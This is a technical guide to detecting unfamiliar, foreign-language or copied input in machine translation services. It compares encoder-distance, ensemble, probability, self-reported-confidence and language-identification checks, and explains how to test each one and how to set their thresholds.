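Output probability does well on this test because it depends only on the words in the model's output. Entropy scored only 28.1% because it also counts alternatives that may belong to other good translations. Disagreement between ensemble members can miss an error if they all give high probability to the same wrong word.

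Output probability had a smaller advantage over disagreement in finding errors on medical text than on news. In a version of the test that translated with per-sequence averaging, it led the best disagreement score by 16 points on English-German news but by only 7 on medical summaries. For English to French, the lead fell from 6 points to almost nothing. Disagreement may therefore be more useful for finding errors when the text differs more from the training data.

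These ratios can make the practical benefit look larger than it is. A good translation may count as an error because it shares few words with the reference. Translation quality is also spread fairly evenly over sentences, so even the best possible ordering of them improves the average only slightly faster than a random one. A ratio of 45.8% means the detector achieves a little under half of that small gain.

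A service that needs both kinds of detection should check the input first. If it ranked everything by output probability, copied French sentences would rank among the most reliable translations. After the input check removes them, the service can use output probability to help choose which of the remaining translations a person should review.

### Choosing scores for the available access

The choice of score also depends on which parts of the system a developer can use.

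| Available to the developer | Scores to try | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder vectors and a sample of familiar text | Mahalanobis distance, plain or relative | Depends on how the token vectors are combined, and may miss mild shifts |
| Several separately trained models | RMI, or the variance of probability | Fails if every model copies with the same confidence |
| Token probabilities from one model | Average negative log-probability, for ranking translations | Rates copied sentences as safe |
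| Text only | Language and overlap checks, stated confidence | Misses most garbled or specialised text in the right language |

Encoder distance is the best starting point for a developer with a single dedicated translation model. It takes little computation, and because it does not depend on the output, the developer can use it to reject an input before translation begins. Ensemble scores are worth adding if the service already runs several models to improve its translations. Training an ensemble only for detection is harder to justify, and ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained model detected French poorly in tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues.

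Users of commercial language models usually can't access the internal vectors. Some models return the probabilities of the chosen token and a few alternatives, so users can estimate entropy, but others return only text.

### Asking a language model how confident it is

A user can ask a language model to state its confidence, which requires no access to probabilities. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested this with two open models from 2024, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. The models had translated English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, and human annotators had marked the errors in each translation. For each model and language, the researchers used 100 translations for development and the other 534 for testing. They tuned a threshold for each method and model, but developed the prompts using only Aya23's translations into Czech.

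The models received five different prompts. One was to list doubtful passages. The other four were to rate each word or each token, either with a number from 0 to 1 or with a phrase from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The models were not told that the translations were their own.

The main measure was the F1 score for finding wrong tokens. It is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged tokens that are wrong and the share of wrong tokens that the method flags, so perfect detection scores 1. The table gives averages over the five languages.

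| Method | Aya23 | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| List of doubtful passages | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Phrase for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Phrase for each token | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Every method beat guessing, but none was reliable. The best result for any single language was 0.23. Rating each word with a phrase was the best method for Llama3-70B and the worst for Aya23, so a developer cannot assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another. When asked for numbers, both models used only multiples of 0.1, so their ratings were coarse.

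Entropy was better calibrated than stated confidence. After rescaling, its average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.06 for Aya23 and 0.05 for Llama3-70B, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 for the confidence stated for each word. A well-calibrated method can still fail to detect errors. If 95% of tokens are correct, a method that gives every token a confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated but does not separate the wrong tokens from the correct ones.

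Stated confidence had almost no correlation with probability or entropy, so the two kinds of signal might work better together, but Marashian and colleagues did not test this. Their experiments also measured errors in translations of English, so they don't show whether a model would report low confidence after copying a French sentence. Checking the output's language is a more direct way to detect such copying.

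### Checking the language

Language identifiers are small, fast programs that usually recognise a language from short sequences of letters. Running one on the input detects foreign sentences, whether or not the translation model copies them, and running one on the output detects text in the wrong language.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language identifiers on several collections, including web text labelled by volunteers who mostly knew the languages well. GlotLID did best on 76 languages that seven of the identifiers support, with an average F1 score of 91.6%. On a smaller sample of these languages, it scored 93.5% against 91.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and used far less computation.

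Clean test sentences make identifiers look better than they are on ordinary text. GlotLID scored 96.5% on professionally translated sentences and 68.6% on the web text, counting only languages it supports. The two collections cover different languages, which may explain part of the gap. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) reports a similar drop in GlotLID's average for the languages with the most available data, from 99.7% on clean sentences to 75.4% on tweets.

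Published false-positive rates can also mislead. GlotLID's average rate of 0.1% on the 76 languages is the share of text in other languages that wrongly receives a given label. The developer of an English-German service needs to know how often English text receives any wrong label. If each of the 75 other labels were assigned to 0.1% of English sentences, the identifier would mislabel 7.5% of them. The true figure for English is probably much lower, but the developer should measure it on the service's own input.

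Some kinds of text cause particular trouble:

- **Short text.** *OpenLID-v3* (2026) notes that short web texts can be valid in more than one language, as "Hotel Berlin" is in English and German. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues removed lines of fewer than ten characters from their test because the task had little meaning for them.
- **Names.** *OpenLID-v3* also warns that identifiers may learn to associate a language with names that are common in its training text. An English sentence about several French politicians could then be mistaken for French.
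- **Mixed languages.** Ojo and colleagues gave identifiers sentences that mixed English and German and took the two most probable languages for each. The best identifier found both languages in only 6.3% of the sentences. A French quotation inside an English sentence may therefore go unnoticed.
- **Unusual spelling and repetition.** Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, used an identifier to collect text in Oromo, an East African language. Half of the result was English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times, because its letter sequences are common in Oromo.

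A few precautions reduce these errors. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that lowercasing the text and removing digits and punctuation made identifiers more robust. A service can also limit the labels to languages it is likely to receive, and ask the user to confirm the language of very short inputs instead of rejecting them.

Output checks remain useful for general language models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) asked models in English to answer in another language. They checked the language of each line longer than four words, since the language identifier was less precise on shorter ones. GPT-4o used the right language in every checked line in 92.4% of responses, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 81.4%. These models are two years old and the tasks were not limited to translation, so current translation systems may do better.

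### Checking for copied text

Checking the output language misses copies when the input is already in the target language. If an English-German model receives German text and returns it unchanged, the output is in the expected language. Comparing the output with the source catches this case.

Ott and colleagues counted copies in training data by looking for an overlap of at least half of the distinct words, and the same rule works here. Liu and colleagues applied this limit to translations of the 3,003 sentences of newstest2014. The overlap was above one half in 20 outputs of an English-German model trained from scratch, 50 outputs of a pretrained model and nine of the human references. Even if all 20 outputs from the model trained from scratch were correct translations, the check would have wrongly flagged only 0.7% of its outputs.

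Proper nouns made up about 67% of the correctly copied words in the same references, prepositions such as "in" 13% and numerals 9%. False alarms should therefore occur mostly in short sentences with many names. For example, "Anna Weber met Paul Martin in Berlin" becomes "Anna Weber traf Paul Martin in Berlin", and the two sentences share six of their eight distinct words, or 75%.

Ignoring capitalised words solves this example. Only "met", "traf" and "in" remain, and only "in" appears in both sentences. The rule would still catch a German sentence copied in full, because its verbs, articles and adverbs are in lower case. For much the same reason, Marchisio and colleagues left capitalised words out of their list for spotting stray English words. The rule fails on text written entirely in capitals, such as some of the audiobook transcripts used as unfamiliar input, because no words would be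 left to compare.

A language model can make the comparison more flexibly. Wu and colleagues gave a model the source and the translation and prompted it to count an error only if text that needed translating remained in the source language. This avoids flagging names that are correctly copied, but it takes more computation, and the judging model can make mistakes.

Developers already use such checks to screen human translations. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) checked professional translations for the wrong language, copied source text and large differences in length, among other things.

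The next table shows what each check should do in an English-German service, apart from the errors just described.

| Input and output | Input language | Output language | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, copied | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| German, copied | Flags | Passes | Flags |
| French, translated into German | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| English, copied | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| Scrambled English, put into German words | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |
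| Specialised English, translated badly | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Scrambling word order leaves most letter sequences intact, so a language identifier will probably still label the text as English. A service needs distance or disagreement scores for the cases in the last two rows. The simple checks address the problem of foreign input directly, and a developer should measure what a more complicated score adds to them.

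### Testing each kind of text separately

A single average over all unfamiliar text can hide the fact that a detector ranks one kind of it as safer than familiar text. If the English-German tests of Malinin and Gales had pooled equal numbers of scrambled, audiobook, German and French sentences, total uncertainty would have had an overall ROC-AUC of 54%. Someone who saw only that score would think the detector was merely weak, and would miss that it ranks most French sentences as safer than ordinary English.

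The tests should therefore include at least these groups, with a ROC-AUC for each:

- **Foreign text,** including the target language and at least one other language. One foreign language is not enough, since RMI detected French well and German badly with the same English-French models.
- **Damaged text,** such as scrambled words or typing errors. Adding typos to a growing share of the words, as in *At the Edge of Understanding*, shows how much damage the detector needs before it responds.
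- **Text from other subjects and styles,** with a measure of translation quality. A low detection score matters less if the model translates the text well.

Each group should contain both short and long sentences, because averaging can hide copying in long ones. The familiar set should include the difficult cases that real users send, such as headlines, lists of names and sentences that quote another language. All the text should be prepared in the same way. If only the unfamiliar sentences are in capitals, the test may measure how well the detector recognizes capitals.

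A ROC-AUC below 50% can also arise by chance in a small test. If a score carries no information, its measured ROC-AUC has a standard error of

√((n + m + 1) / (12nm))

for n familiar and m unfamiliar sentences. With 100 of each, this is 4.1 percentage points, so a result of 45% is weak evidence of a reversed ranking. With 3,000 of each, it is 0.7 points and the same result would be clear. This error covers only the choice of sentences. Retraining the translation model can change the scores much more, so the developer should repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

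If a group scores clearly below 50%, it is better to add another check for that group, such as language identification for French, and then test the combination. Changing the threshold will not help, and reversing the score would damage detection in the other groups.

### Setting the threshold

The usual method is to set the threshold so that the detector passes 95% of a sample of familiar sentences that were not used to build it. With 1,000 such sentences, the true share of familiar text that the detector flags will probably be between 3.6% and 6.4%, rather than exactly 5%. A smaller sample widens this range.

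Suppose a service receives 10,000 sentences, of which 100 are unfamiliar. At this threshold, the detector flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar sentences, which is 495 false alarms. If it has the average FPR95 of 70.4% that Hofmann and colleagues measured for AP-OOD, it lets 70 of the unfamiliar sentences through and catches 30. Only about 6% of the 525 flagged sentences are unfamiliar. (The "false positives" in the name FPR95 are the unfamiliar sentences that the detector accepts, not the false alarms.)

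Caswell and colleagues give the general formula. If a share x of the input is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share r of unfamiliar sentences and a share f of familiar ones, the share of flags that are correct is

xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

In their example, a rare language appears on 10,000 of 100 billion web pages. If an identifier recognised 99% of those pages and wrongly accepted only 0.01% of the others, less than 0.1% of the text it collected would be in that language.

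The next table applies the formula to the translation service. The last row assumes that the scores for familiar and unfamiliar text follow bell curves of equal width.

| Situation, for 10,000 sentences | False alarms | Unfamiliar sentences caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unfamiliar, FPR95 of 70.4% | 495 | 30 | 6% |
| 1,000 unfamiliar, same detector | 450 | 296 | 40% |
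| 100 unfamiliar, FPR95 of 49% | 495 | 51 | 9% |
| 100 unfamiliar, first detector with 1% false alarms | 99 | 11 | 10% |

How often unfamiliar text appears matters more here than the improvement in the detector. AP-OOD reached an FPR95 of 49% with web sentences as examples of unfamiliar text, which still leaves ten false alarms for each correct flag. A detector that is useful for a public website, where people paste in all kinds of text, may therefore be a nuisance in an office where nearly every document is ordinary.

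A check made for one specific problem can detect it much more accurately. If all 100 unfamiliar sentences were in a foreign language, and a language identifier caught 95 of them while mislabelling 0.5% of the English sentences, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and about two thirds of its flags would be correct.

Combining checks increases false alarms. Three independent checks that each flag 5% of familiar text will together flag about 14% of it. The developer should choose an acceptable overall false alarm rate and tighten the individual thresholds until the combined system meets it.

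The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In the first row of the table, a person would have to review about 18 sentences to find one that is unfamiliar. That is worthwhile only if missing such a sentence is worse than having to do 18 reviews, which may be true of medical instructions but probably not of restaurant menus. If reviewing is too expensive, the service can show a warning or ask the user to confirm the language, so a false alarm takes up only a few seconds.

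After launch, reviewers also need to see some of the sentences that the detector accepted, because these include the unfamiliar ones it missed. In the example, 70 of the 9,475 accepted sentences are unfamiliar, or 0.7%. A random sample of 500 would contain about four of them, enough to show that the detector misses some but too few to estimate the rate precisely. Any that reviewers find can go into the next round of tests, grouped by kind of text.
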